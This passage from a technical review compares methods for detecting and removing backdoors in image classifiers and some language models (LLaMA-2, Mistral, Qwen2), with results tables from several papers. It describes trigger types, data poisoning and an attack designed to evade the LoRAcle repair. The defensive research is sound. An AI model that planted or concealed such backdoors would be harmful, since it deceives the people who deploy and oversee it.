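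TICU draws triggers from a distribution that the defender has to estimate from poisoned training data, because it has no trigger reconstruction of its own. In the experiments, an existing tool called CUBE grouped the training texts and flagged small, tight clusters as suspicious. Chapagain and colleagues then took the words, phrases or sentence structure that were unusually common in the flagged texts. The defender can therefore start without knowing the trigger but must have the data that contains it, whereas BTI-DBF needs only the model and some clean images.

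Chapagain and colleagues compared each repaired model's accuracy on triggered text with that of a model retrained from scratch on clean data. TICU's gap was smaller than the strongest rival's in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. For LLaMA-2 on film reviews with the sentence-structure trigger, the gap was 0.36 percentage points, against 12.10 for the best alternative. TICU failed against the same kind of trigger on Mistral with news articles, where the gap was 31.70 points and 69% of triggered texts from other classes still got the attacker's label. Chapagain and colleagues didn't test how much of this failure comes from errors in the estimated triggers.

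TICU's ablations are the closest available test of the feature-distance term in BTI-DBF, because Xu, Huang and colleagues never ran their loss without it. Removing the alignment of hidden representations made the attack more successful, though generally less than removing the alignment of predictions did. Removing the term that keeps the weights near their original values weakened the defense most. For Qwen2 on news articles with the rare-word trigger, the share of triggered texts that got the attacker's label rose from 9% to 41%. However, Chapagain and colleagues gave representation alignment only a tenth of the weight of prediction alignment, so the term might matter more in BTI-DBF, where it has the same weight as the others.

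## Whether the reconstructed trigger matches the real one

A defender who reconstructs a trigger doesn't have the real one to compare it with, but researchers do because they planted the backdoor themselves. They score reconstructions in four ways, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | Question | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | How often does the model give the candidate label to pictures with the reconstructed trigger? | The trigger may exploit a weakness that nobody planted |
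| Target label | Is that label the attacker's? | The trigger may reach it by another route |
| Feature match | Does the reconstructed trigger produce hidden features like the real one's? | The remaining difference may be the part that matters |
| False alarms | How many clean models does the method flag? | The method may also miss backdoored ones |

For a suspect model, a defender can compute only the success rate. The false-alarm rate requires other models known to be clean, and the remaining two require knowledge of the attack.

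### Finding the right label

Xu, Huang and colleagues compared BTI-DBF with five other methods on CIFAR-10, using the same test they used to compare layers, with ten models per attack and five runs on each model. The table shows the share of the 50 runs in which the model assigned the attacker's label to the generated pictures more often than any other label. Chance is 10%. "Pixel" is a 2022 pixel-space method that works without a mask, and "Topological" is the method of that name from UNICORN's tests.

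| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Pixel | Topological | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended noise | 100% | 100% | 96% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Patch, clean-label | 100% | 100% | 94% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 16% | 16% | 28% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| Input-aware | 18% | 16% | 24% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
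| BppAttack | 16% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

FeatureRE comes last on all three fixed patterns. On the other triggers, which it was designed for, it does no better than Neural Cleanse, and both perform close to chance. UNICORN does well on warps but not on input-aware triggers or BppAttack.

UNICORN's result on BppAttack can be consistent with its own paper, where its reconstructed BppAttack trigger worked 99.33% of the time. If the search can find a working trigger for several labels, a high success rate on the attacker's label doesn't distinguish that label from the others. The result also depends on how Xu, Huang and colleagues chose among the ten triggers that a label-by-label scan produces. They used Neural Cleanse's rule for Pixel, but don't say which rule they used for FeatureRE or UNICORN.

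BTI-DBF also found the right label in at least 94% of runs for every attack on GTSRB and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. UNICORN's score on warps fell to 34% on GTSRB and 28% on the ImageNet subset, still far above chance (about 2% and 1%).

The feature mask accounts for most of BTI-DBF's advantage. When Xu, Huang and colleagues ran the method on CIFAR-10 with every mask value set to 0, it found the right target label in only 24% of runs on warping triggers and 22% on input-aware triggers, similar to competing methods. Neither the mask search nor the U-Net's objective uses the target label, so this result is good evidence that the mask directs the U-Net towards the planted backdoor.

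### Why a small feature distance can mislead

Xu, Huang and colleagues also measured the distance between the features of the generated pictures and those of pictures with the real trigger, where a smaller distance means a closer match.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 8.20 | 22.52 | 18.34 | 7.81 |
| Blended noise | 6.49 | 33.10 | 2.19 | 1.79 |
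| Patch, clean-label | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Input-aware | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| BppAttack | 11.75 | 11.79 | 12.38 | 6.38 |

In every row, BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers are the closest to the real ones or tied for closest. But a smaller distance doesn't reliably mean that a method found the right label. Neural Cleanse has a distance of 0.09 on both the clean-label patch, where it always found the right label, and the input-aware trigger, where it rarely did. On warps, UNICORN is further from the real trigger than Neural Cleanse, yet it found the right label five times as often. Pixel's patch triggers were 71.12 from the real ones, the largest distance on CIFAR-10, but Pixel found the right label every time.

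The three-feature model from the explanation of FeatureRE shows how this can happen. The real trigger turns the features (3, 1, 0) into (3, 1, 4). Suppose one reconstruction overshoots and produces (3, 1, 9), which makes the model predict the target label, while another leaves the features at (3, 1, 0) and has no effect. The ineffective reconstruction counts as the closer match because its features are at distance 4 from those the real trigger produces, while the other's are at distance 5.

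Cosine similarity, which Wang and colleagues used for UNICORN, ranks these two correctly, at 0.95 for the overshoot and 0.62 for the untouched picture. But 0.62 is high for a picture that hasn't been changed. UNICORN's similarities lacked the untouched picture as a baseline, and feature distances need it too. Without it, the tiny distances on input-aware triggers could just mean that the real trigger barely moves the features on this scale.

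Xu, Huang and colleagues noticed the mismatch for Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE and left the explanation to future work. The mismatch also affects their own method, BTI-DBF. Removing its mask brought its blended-noise reconstructions slightly closer to the real trigger (1.53 instead of 1.79), but the share of runs that identified the right label fell from 100% to 42%. On ImageNet, UNICORN's input-aware triggers were slightly closer than BTI-DBF's (0.27 against 0.29), but they identified the right label in 32% of runs, compared with 100% for BTI-DBF.

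### A retest on 360 models

All the models in that comparison had backdoors, so it couldn't measure how often the methods wrongly flag clean models. Xu, Liu and colleagues included clean models when they compared several methods with their own detector, BAN.

BAN detects backdoors without reconstructing a trigger. It makes limited changes to the model's weights, chosen to cause as much error as possible on clean pictures. In a backdoored model, many of the resulting mistakes go to the target label, because the backdoor provides a shortcut to it, while in a clean model they spread over the labels. To strengthen the effect, BAN finds the benign features with a mask like BTI-DBF's, plus the size penalty, and passes only the remaining features to the head. It flags the model if the predictions concentrate on one label.

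The test used CIFAR-10 and three architectures: ResNet-18, VGG16 and DenseNet121. Each architecture had 20 clean models and 20 backdoored models for each of five attacks. The table sums the results across the three architectures, so each count is out of 60. The BTI-DBF results are for the repaired version, with the size penalty.

| | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | Repaired BTI-DBF | BAN |
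|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch models flagged | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended-noise models flagged | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Warp models flagged | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Input-aware models flagged | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| BppAttack models flagged | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Average accuracy | 60.56% | 72.50% | 78.61% | 86.39% | 97.22% |

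The averages are a poor guide to which method is best because they include five backdoored models for every clean one. A detector that flagged every model would score 83.3%, higher than Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN. If clean and backdoored models count equally, Neural Cleanse scores 76%, FeatureRE 77%, UNICORN 74%, the repaired BTI-DBF 86% and BAN 98%. FeatureRE and UNICORN then do about as well overall as Neural Cleanse. They find many backdoors that it misses, but they also raise false alarms where it raises none.

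UNICORN wrongly flagged 6 of the 20 clean ResNet-18 models, 6 of the VGG16 models and 8 of the DenseNet121 models. It also flagged 8 of the 20 DenseNet121 models with a BppAttack backdoor, the same number as among the clean ones, so its results there didn't help distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. Some of its correct detections elsewhere may also be luck, since a detection counts as correct even if UNICORN didn't find the attacker's label.

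In practice, most models that a defender checks are probably clean, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, UNICORN's rates in this test would produce about 40 false alarms for each real detection. More labels would probably raise the false-alarm rate, because each one gives the search another chance to find a trigger that works on a clean model. If that chance were equal and independent across labels, a 30% false-alarm rate with ten labels would mean about 3.5% per label. With the 43 labels of GTSRB, the method would wrongly flag 78% of clean models.

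These figures reflect some tuning. With UNICORN's default settings, Xu, Liu and colleagues found that its triggers could mislead any model, so it flagged every clean one. They changed several limits, including the mask size, which they cut from 10% of the representation to 1%. This may make the reconstructed triggers match the real ones less closely, because the same cut made them much less similar in UNICORN's own tests.

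### Why FeatureRE did better in its own tests

On ResNet-18, FeatureRE detected 14 of the 20 patch models, 15 of the warp models and 15 of the input-aware models in the BAN retest, compared with 20, 18 and 19 in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

Xu, Liu and colleagues loosened FeatureRE's default limits because, they report, the defaults failed even on patches. They raised the limit on image change from 0.15 to 0.2, the limit on mask size from 5% to 6% of the features, and the limit on spread from 0.25 to 1.2. The last change nearly removes the requirement that triggered images lie close to one hyperplane. But in FeatureRE's original tests, looser limits had helped it find more backdoors, so the new settings could explain extra false alarms but would not easily explain the missed backdoors.

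Another possible explanation is the way FeatureRE scores a trigger. Its success test runs only the model's head, so a trigger can pass even if the image the U-Net produces wouldn't fool the whole model. Xu, Huang and colleagues ran the images through the whole model, and FeatureRE's poor results on warps and input-aware triggers in their comparison are consistent with this explanation.

This can't be the full explanation, though. UNICORN always tests its triggers on the whole model, and it also did badly on input-aware triggers and BppAttack in that comparison. It's also unclear whether the explanation applies to the BAN retest. Xu, Liu and colleagues list changes to FeatureRE's limits and learning rate but none to its scoring, so they probably scored inserted features as well. Scoring the same set of FeatureRE triggers both ways would show how much the choice matters, but none of these papers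 reports this test.

The backdoored models may also have differed, since each group trained its own. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that patch backdoors leave only weak traces in the hidden features. As for the false alarms, FeatureRE's published procedure ends with a test that discards triggers nobody planted, and Xu, Liu and colleagues don't mention using it.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A search for a small change that works on most pictures can find a pattern that also exists in clean models instead of the planted trigger. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2017 that a single faint pattern, called a universal adversarial perturbation, can make an ordinary classifier wrong about most pictures. These perturbations exploit features that the model learned from normal training data.

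*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the TrojAI final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a method called Ex-Ray for telling them apart. It rests on the same idea as FeatureRE's final test. Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest set of hidden features that distinguishes two classes, such that swapping those features between pictures also swaps the predicted labels. It then finds the features that distinguish ordinary pictures of the first class from the same pictures with the reconstructed trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger works by making one class look like the other, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural.

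The three-feature model gives different labels to the picture (3, 1, 0) and an ordinary picture of the target class, (1, 2, 0). Swapping only their first features or only their second features doesn't exchange the labels, but swapping both does. Those two features therefore make up the natural difference between the classes. A trigger that raises $a_2$ to 8 makes the target label win by 8 to 3, but Ex-Ray would dismiss it because it only exaggerates a feature that pictures of the target class already have. A trigger that raises $a_3$ uses a feature outside the natural difference, which suggests that someone planted the trigger.

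Reese and colleagues report that Ex-Ray improved the overall accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and of ABS by 17–41%. But Ex-Ray could also reject a planted trigger that works by imitating the target class.

Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker can potentially exploit a natural trigger just like a planted one, which makes the distinction between a flawed model and a sabotaged one less clear. Unlearning a natural trigger may therefore fix a real weakness, but if the defender mistakes it for the planted trigger, the backdoor can remain in the model.

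### Results on held-out models

In the comparisons above, researchers tested rival methods on models they had trained themselves. The TrojAI programme instead ran competitive rounds that tested teams' detectors on models the teams hadn't seen. Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction "arguably the most successful approach" in those rounds, especially as the models grew larger. The main alternative, which looks for statistical anomalies in the weights, was faster but became much less effective on large, complex models. Trigger reconstruction achieved acceptable scores in more than half of the rounds, which also covered language models, object detectors and game-playing agents.

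The programme measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the four image-classification rounds from June 2020 to February 2021, a team led by Purdue University scored between 0.90 and 0.92. The research institute SRI scored between 0.88 and 0.93 in the three rounds for which the report lists its results, and Indiana University scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in the same three. The details of a method evidently mattered a lot. Indiana's detector must often have been confident and wrong in August 2020, because its cross-entropy was 6.19, while assigning every model a 50% probability of being backdoored would have given 0.69.

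SRI's Topological method reconstructs several candidate triggers and measures their shape and colour as well as how well they change labels, so it does not rely on the success rate alone. A second neural network then classifies the model as clean or backdoored from these measurements. However, this network must be trained on models already known to be clean or backdoored, and its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in their number.

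These scores are good evidence for trigger reconstruction in general, but they provide very little evidence about the feature-space methods. Four of the five image-classification rounds in the results took place before FeatureRE was published, and the results for the fifth, in September 2022, list only SRI. The image triggers included polygon-shaped patches and Instagram filters, so at least some went beyond fixed patterns.

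Reese and colleagues warn that methods like FeatureRE may transfer less well between architectures, because they depend on how a particular model represents images. The BAN retest gives this some support. FeatureRE's average accuracy was 78% on ResNet-18 and 80% on DenseNet121, but only 59% on VGG16. Wang and colleagues had earlier measured at least 80% on VGG16 for every attack.

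## Removal of filter, warping and sample-specific backdoors compared

FeatureRE and BTI-DBF can remove most backdoors that use warps or input-aware triggers. But in tests by Xu, Liu and colleagues, a short round of ordinary training on clean images removed the same kinds of backdoor almost as well, without reconstructing a trigger. A low attack success rate (ASR) after repair therefore doesn't show that the reconstruction was responsible.

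### Results from three papers

The table combines removal results from the papers that introduced FeatureRE, BTI-DBF and BAN. Each group trained its own backdoored models, so methods can be compared fairly only within one group's rows. Wang and colleagues gave every method 10 clean pictures per class, or 100 on CIFAR-10. Xu, Huang and colleagues used 5% of the training pictures, or 2,500 on CIFAR-10. Xu, Liu and colleagues used the same share, but took pictures the backdoored models hadn't trained on. Each cell gives benign accuracy (BA) followed by ASR, both as percentages.

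| Tests | Dataset | Trigger | Before repair | I-BAU | FeatureRE | BTI-DBF | Clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureRE paper | MNIST | Warp | 99.22 / 94.52 | 94.87 / 0.22 | 99.20 / 0.63 | – | – |
| | GTSRB | Warp | 99.02 / 99.70 | 91.74 / 0.86 | 98.42 / 0.00 | – | – |
| | CIFAR-10 | Filter | 91.30 / 98.98 | 87.45 / 18.22 | 91.26 / 0.29 | – | – |
| | CIFAR-10 | Warp | 91.84 / 98.17 | 87.52 / 6.84 | 91.79 / 0.04 | – | – |
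| | CIFAR-10 | Input-aware | 91.62 / 92.44 | 86.88 / 10.33 | 91.43 / 0.38 | – | – |
| BTI-DBF paper | CIFAR-10 | Warp | 94.53 / 99.59 | 90.66 / 2.88 | 93.75 / 0.02 | 90.82 / 0.94 | – |
| | CIFAR-10 | Input-aware | 94.07 / 99.41 | 91.11 / 9.63 | 93.23 / 0.39 | 91.91 / 1.22 | – |
| | CIFAR-10 | BppAttack | 93.88 / 99.99 | 88.35 / 3.97 | 91.85 / 100 | 90.98 / 5.02 | – |
| | GTSRB | Warp | 97.87 / 99.96 | 96.38 / 0.00 | 97.88 / 11.23 | 95.56 / 0.00 | – |
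| | GTSRB | Input-aware | 97.22 / 99.81 | 95.55 / 0.05 | 97.23 / 0.00 | 93.64 / 0.00 | – |
| | GTSRB | BppAttack | 97.66 / 99.98 | 95.21 / 0.02 | 94.59 / 62.98 | 94.82 / 0.01 | – |
| | ImageNet, 100 classes | Warp | 74.44 / 99.85 | 72.87 / 95.94 | 73.86 / 5.39 | 70.35 / 3.38 | – |
| | ImageNet, 100 classes | Input-aware | 73.76 / 99.76 | 54.61 / 15.22 | 72.66 / 27.48 | 69.93 / 5.52 | – |
| | ImageNet, 100 classes | BppAttack | 63.33 / 99.83 | 58.92 / 96.09 | 61.43 / 99.65 | 60.69 / 8.58 | – |
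| BAN paper | CIFAR-10 | Warp | 93.57 / 99.37 | – | 93.67 / 0.03 | 90.30 / 4.89 | 93.05 / 1.10 |
| | CIFAR-10 | Input-aware | 93.17 / 97.88 | – | 92.73 / 0.00 | 89.54 / 1.59 | 94.11 / 0.46 |
| | CIFAR-10 | BppAttack | 94.29 / 99.93 | – | 94.21 / 98.13 | 90.61 / 2.73 | 93.85 / 4.46 |

With 10 pictures per class, FeatureRE reduced the ASR to below 1% on every trigger that Wang and colleagues tested and lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. I-BAU reduced accuracy by about 4 to 7 points and left an ASR of 18.22% on filters. FeatureRE is the better choice for a defender with so few pictures.

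The pixel-space method, I-BAU, is much more competitive when it has more clean data. On GTSRB, it cut the attack success rate of all three triggers to almost zero and kept slightly more accuracy than BTI-DBF, even though it trains against one fixed pattern at a time, which can't reproduce a warp.

I-BAU did much worse on the ImageNet subset. It left the warp and BppAttack backdoors almost fully working. On the input-aware model, it lowered accuracy by 19 points and still left an ASR of 15.22%. BTI-DBF was the only one of the five methods compared to reduce ASR below 10% on all three triggers, and it lowered accuracy by about 3 to 4 points. These results are the best evidence that BTI-DBF's unlearning works.

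Small differences in ASR near zero mean little. The tests evidently leave out pictures that already belong to the target class, since otherwise even a perfectly repaired CIFAR-10 model would score about 10%. A model with 93% accuracy mislabels 7% of pictures. If those mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 0.8% of pictures get the target label, so an ASR of 1.10% is about what a model without a backdoor would score. FeatureRE can go lower because flipping the backdoor features makes the target label less likely whenever the trigger is present.

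### FeatureRE fails on BppAttack

Two groups tested FeatureRE on BppAttack, and it failed for both. The colour-quantization trigger still succeeded at least 98% of the time on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset, and 62.98% of the time on GTSRB. Wang and colleagues hadn't tested FeatureRE on BppAttack, although three of them had designed that attack.

Looking for the wrong target label probably doesn't by itself explain why FeatureRE removed BppAttack less completely than warping and input-aware backdoors. In the label tests by Xu, Huang and colleagues, FeatureRE rarely found the attacker's label on BppAttack, but it did almost as badly on the other two attacks, whose backdoors it removed almost completely on CIFAR-10.

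The flip might explain the mismatch, because it uses only the feature mask, while the label tests used images generated by the U-Net. FeatureRE could have found the right features without producing images that fool the whole model. The removal tests may also have supplied the correct label, which would make the repair easier.

FeatureRE's mask may be too small for BppAttack. On one BppAttack model, BTI-DBF's original mask search left nearly twice as many activations outside its mask as on a warp model, and more than twice as many as FeatureRE flips by default. This explanation is only a guess, because the number of activations left out isn't a reliable measure of how many carry the backdoor. Running FeatureRE on BppAttack with larger masks would test it.

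### Ordinary fine-tuning on clean pictures

Xu, Liu and colleagues included a control that the FeatureRE and BTI-DBF comparisons lacked. They trained the backdoored CIFAR-10 models for 25 more passes over the 2,500 clean pictures, with correct labels and a small learning rate of 0.005. This cut the ASR to 1.10% for warps, 0.46% for input-aware triggers and 4.46% for BppAttack. Accuracy fell by about half a point on two of the models and rose by almost a point on the input-aware one. With BTI-DBF, accuracy on the same models fell by between 3 and 4 points.

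The same kind of control had almost no effect on patch backdoors in the Neural Cleanse tests, but it removes so much of these three backdoors that a reconstructed trigger can improve on it very little.

This is a bigger problem for BTI-DBF than for FeatureRE, because BTI-DBF's unlearning includes 100 passes of ordinary training on clean pictures, which alone might have removed these backdoors. FeatureRE doesn't change the classifier's weights, so its low ASR must come from the flipped features. That is good evidence that its mask finds features the backdoor needs, but it doesn't show that a defender with 2,500 clean pictures needs to find those features.

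Other researchers have also found these backdoors easy to disrupt. *SoK* (2023), an evaluation of trigger characteristics, tested warps and ISSBA, the attack that hides different noise in each picture, against fine-pruning, which removes some of a network's neurons and then fine-tunes the rest. Even without pruning, fine-tuning sharply reduced the ASR of both attacks on CIFAR-10.

*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) reports similar results across seven defences. When the attacker poisoned 5% of the training data, the defences reduced the warping backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) from 94.00% to between 0.69% and 10.31%. An ISSBA backdoor with 1% poisoning was weaker before any defence, with an ASR of 40.60%, and every defence reduced this to about 3% or less.

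### Where fine-tuning falls short

The control used 25 times as many CIFAR-10 pictures as Wang and colleagues gave their defender. They report no plain fine-tuning run, but they do report results for NAD, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean pictures and uses that copy as a teacher while fine-tuning the original. With 100 pictures, NAD left an ASR of 28.23% on filters, 27.52% on warps and 34.00% on input-aware triggers, and accuracy fell by 7 to 10 points. Plain fine-tuning might do somewhat better or worse, but the result suggests that it would work poorly with so little data, which is when FeatureRE is most useful.

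More data doesn't guarantee success. In the tests by Xu, Huang and colleagues, NAD had 2,500 images and still left BppAttack with an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.90%. BTI-DBF left an ASR of 42.31% on BppAttack after one cycle, which included 20 epochs of training on clean images. In the BAN paper, 25 epochs of training only on clean images left an ASR of 4.46%.

One likely reason for the gap is the choice of clean pictures. Xu, Huang and colleagues took theirs from the training data, so the backdoored models may already have learned to classify nearly all of them correctly. Further training on pictures with almost no error hardly changes the weights, while unfamiliar pictures cause more errors and so change the weights more. The groups also used different models and learning rates, so settling this would require testing the same model with both kinds of picture.

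Results also depend on the model's architecture. Xu, Liu and colleagues repeated their test on a Swin transformer, which compares parts of the picture using attention instead of mainly using convolutions. Input-aware triggers worked 88.71% of the time before repair and 54.63% after plain fine-tuning. BTI-DBF, which reconstructs the trigger, did slightly worse than fine-tuning, leaving a success rate of 61.16%. BAN's own repair, which trains the model to stay accurate even when its weights change in harmful ways, lowered the rate to 9.8%.

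### Neural Cleanse on warps

None of the tests in the main table includes Neural Cleanse, so the table lacks the most direct comparison between pixel-space and feature-space unlearning. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, lists the backdoored model and some clean data as the inputs for plain fine-tuning, Neural Cleanse and I-BAU, so the comparison would be fair.

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), the broadest retest, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran over 3,000 experiments. It used Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN only to detect backdoors, and its list of defences doesn't include FeatureRE, BTI-DBF or plain fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how well any of these six methods removes backdoors.

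*BackdoorMBTI* (2024), another benchmark, does report results for removing warping and ISSBA backdoors with Neural Cleanse. It tested models trained on normal, noisy or partly mislabelled data. Each cell below gives, in per cent, BA, ASR and the share of triggered pictures that the model labels correctly.

| Trigger and training data | Before repair | Clean fine-tuning | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
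| Warp, normal | 77.96 / 99.37 / 0.48 | 78.33 / 9.00 / 48.77 | 50.52 / 1.89 / 32.61 |
| Warp, noisy | 75.31 / 99.22 / 0.57 | 77.06 / 62.61 / 13.40 | 49.54 / 3.54 / 41.93 |
| Warp, mislabelled | 77.85 / 99.52 / 0.36 | 78.78 / 6.51 / 39.38 | 48.30 / 2.80 / 31.24 |
| ISSBA, normal | 77.90 / 99.92 / 0.08 | 79.27 / 2.68 / 76.56 | 48.12 / 6.46 / 16.89 |
| ISSBA, noisy | 75.36 / 99.67 / 0.26 | 77.07 / 2.16 / 75.46 | 49.77 / 1.48 / 28.54 |
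| ISSBA, mislabelled | 77.85 / 99.96 / 0.03 | 78.19 / 2.71 / 76.24 | 49.23 / 1.94 / 25.35 |

Neural Cleanse lowered the warp's ASR to between 1.89% and 3.54%, but accuracy fell to about 50%, which would make the classifier useless. The main cause seems to be unsuitable training settings rather than the stamp, because the loss is nearly the same for every trigger and kind of data, and unlearning lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 points in the original Neural Cleanse paper. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether a stamp can remove a warp backdoor without harming accuracy.

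The share of triggered pictures labelled correctly is more informative. After fine-tuning, the normal warp model gave the attacker's label to only 9.00% of warped pictures, but it gave another 42% some other wrong label and labelled fewer than half correctly. A WaNet warp is too faint for most people to notice and shouldn't cause that many errors in a sound classifier, so the trigger was probably still disrupting the model. Fine-tuning repaired the ISSBA models much better. They labelled about 76% of triggered pictures correctly, close to their accuracy on ordinary pictures.

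The removal tables in the FeatureRE, BTI-DBF and BAN papers give only BA and ASR. Their low ASRs, including the 1.10% for warping backdoors after plain fine-tuning, could therefore hide the same problem.

### *LoRA as Oracle*: choosing between a stamp and fine-tuning

*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) presents LoRAcle, a repair method that distinguishes between compact and image-wide triggers. For each label, LoRAcle freezes the model's original weights, trains a low-rank adapter (a small set of extra weights) towards that label, and measures the resulting change in the weights. If the model already has a shortcut to the label, the adapter should need only a small change, in a direction that the existing weights support.

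Once LoRAcle has a suspected target label, it searches for a mask and pattern, as Neural Cleanse does. If the mask is compact, LoRAcle trains an adapter on pictures stamped with the pattern and paired with their true labels. If the mask is large and diffuse, LoRAcle instead fine-tunes briefly on clean pictures that the model hasn't seen. Arazzi and Nocera report that LoRAcle used the compact-mask method in about 71% of their settings.

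They argue that clean fine-tuning works on image-wide triggers because these triggers share features with ordinary pictures, so training on new pictures changes those features and disturbs the backdoor. This would fit the results for warps and BppAttack, but it can't be the whole explanation, because blended noise also covers the entire picture and still worked 99.99% of the time after plain fine-tuning in the BAN paper.

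Another possible explanation is how the attackers train the model. WaNet and the input-aware attack both train it to ignore imperfect versions of the trigger, so even a small change to the weights could stop it from recognising the exact version. This doesn't explain why fine-tuning easily removed ISSBA, whose attacker only contributes poisoned images.

Arazzi and Nocera don't report separate results for the clean fine-tuning route, so they provide less support for it than their claim suggests. They do report how well the stamp route worked on warps, and the table gives the attack success rate before and after repair.

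| Dataset | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | DenseNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% → 6% | 100% → 6% | 100% → 21% | 79% → 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87% → 7% | 95% → 13% | 98% → 92% | 30% → 13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% → 1% | 95% → 5% | 97% → 57% | 60% → 3% |
| GTSRB | 72% → 4% | 96% → 3% | 99% → 49% | 37% → 7% |

Pixel-space unlearning brought the warp's ASR to 15% or less in every case except DenseNet. That agrees with the earlier result on CLIP, where editing the weights with a pixel-space stamp removed a warp backdoor. But LoRAcle also trains on clean pictures while it unlearns the stamp, so that training may have caused much of the drop here too.

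The results are also somewhat optimistic. Arazzi and Nocera saved the model at several points during the repair and kept the version with the lowest ASR, provided accuracy had fallen by no more than five points. A real defender can't choose this way without the attacker's trigger. The stopping point can matter a lot, and *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) examines fine-tuned models at nine points between 1 and 100 passes.

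One attack that Arazzi and Nocera designed to evade LoRAcle used a faint trigger covering the whole picture. During removal, its ASR swung between 0% and 100% from one pass to the next, so a defender who stopped after the wrong pass could be left with a fully working backdoor.

### Accuracy on larger datasets

Repairs that barely reduce clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 can reduce it much more on larger datasets. Xu, Liu and colleagues ran tests on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images, and on a 200-class subset of ImageNet with 224-by-224-pixel images. Each cell gives BA and ASR, in per cent.

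| Dataset | Trigger | Before repair | Clean fine-tuning | BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | Warp | 58.32 / 99.85 | 51.53 / 1.30 | 39.49 / 0.96 | 50.69 / 0.86 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Input-aware | 58.54 / 99.32 | 51.86 / 1.72 | 38.79 / 0.60 | 50.04 / 0.76 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BppAttack | 60.63 / 99.89 | 57.72 / 0.15 | 46.84 / 0.40 | 57.66 / 0.10 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Warp | 77.01 / 99.74 | 66.71 / 0.78 | 63.47 / 1.00 | 69.95 / 0.58 |
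| ImageNet, 200 classes | Input-aware | 76.72 / 99.75 | 69.91 / 0.42 | 64.33 / 1.24 | 72.18 / 1.30 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | BppAttack | 78.56 / 99.88 | 70.89 / 0.82 | 67.02 / 3.10 | 72.59 / 2.68 |

Every method nearly eliminated the attacks, so the methods differ mainly in accuracy. BTI-DBF, the feature-space method, lost 14 to 20 points on Tiny-ImageNet and 12 to 14 on the ImageNet subset. Plain fine-tuning, the control, lost 3 to 7 and 7 to 10 points respectively. On these models, BTI-DBF had lower accuracy than fine-tuning in every row, with no useful further reduction in ASR.

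Xu, Huang and colleagues had reported accuracy losses of only about 3 to 4 points on their 100-class subset. Xu, Liu and colleagues used BTI-DBF's default settings, and settings tuned for their datasets might have preserved more accuracy. A defender can at least notice the lost accuracy, since measuring it requires only clean images.

Default settings did even more damage in experiments by Abad and colleagues. On the full ImageNet dataset, with 1,000 classes, accuracy fell to about 1–2% with I-BAU and 0.1% with NAD, averaged over the attacks. I-BAU also harmed models that had no backdoor, cutting their average accuracy on CIFAR-100 from about 80% to 39.6%. A defender who repairs every suspect model as a precaution could therefore lose much of the accuracy of the clean ones.

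Abad and colleagues deliberately didn't tune the defences, which they acknowledge probably underestimates some of them. They repeated one CIFAR-100 patch-trigger experiment ten times, and the ASR varied noticeably for more than half of the defences. The single-run results that many papers report can therefore be misleading.

### All-to-all attacks

Xu, Liu and colleagues also tested removal on CIFAR-10 models with all-to-all backdoors, in which the trigger makes the model assign every picture the label after its true one on the list. Each cell gives BA and ASR in per cent.

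| Trigger | Before repair | Clean fine-tuning | BTI-DBF | BAN | FeatureRE, label 0 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp | 93.60 / 91.86 | 92.65 / 18.03 | 91.30 / 1.72 | 92.29 / 1.11 | 93.33 / 91.96 |
| Input-aware | 92.96 / 90.62 | 93.19 / 3.72 | 91.36 / 3.72 | 92.31 / 1.13 | 93.06 / 91.20 |
| BppAttack | 94.45 / 84.68 | 93.90 / 1.58 | 90.16 / 2.05 | 93.23 / 1.38 | 94.32 / 83.87 |

In the BAN paper, BTI-DBF improves on plain fine-tuning most clearly for the warping trigger. It reduced the ASR to 1.72%, compared with 18.03% for fine-tuning, but lost 1.35 more points of accuracy. On the other two triggers, fine-tuning reduced the ASR as much or slightly more and kept more accuracy.

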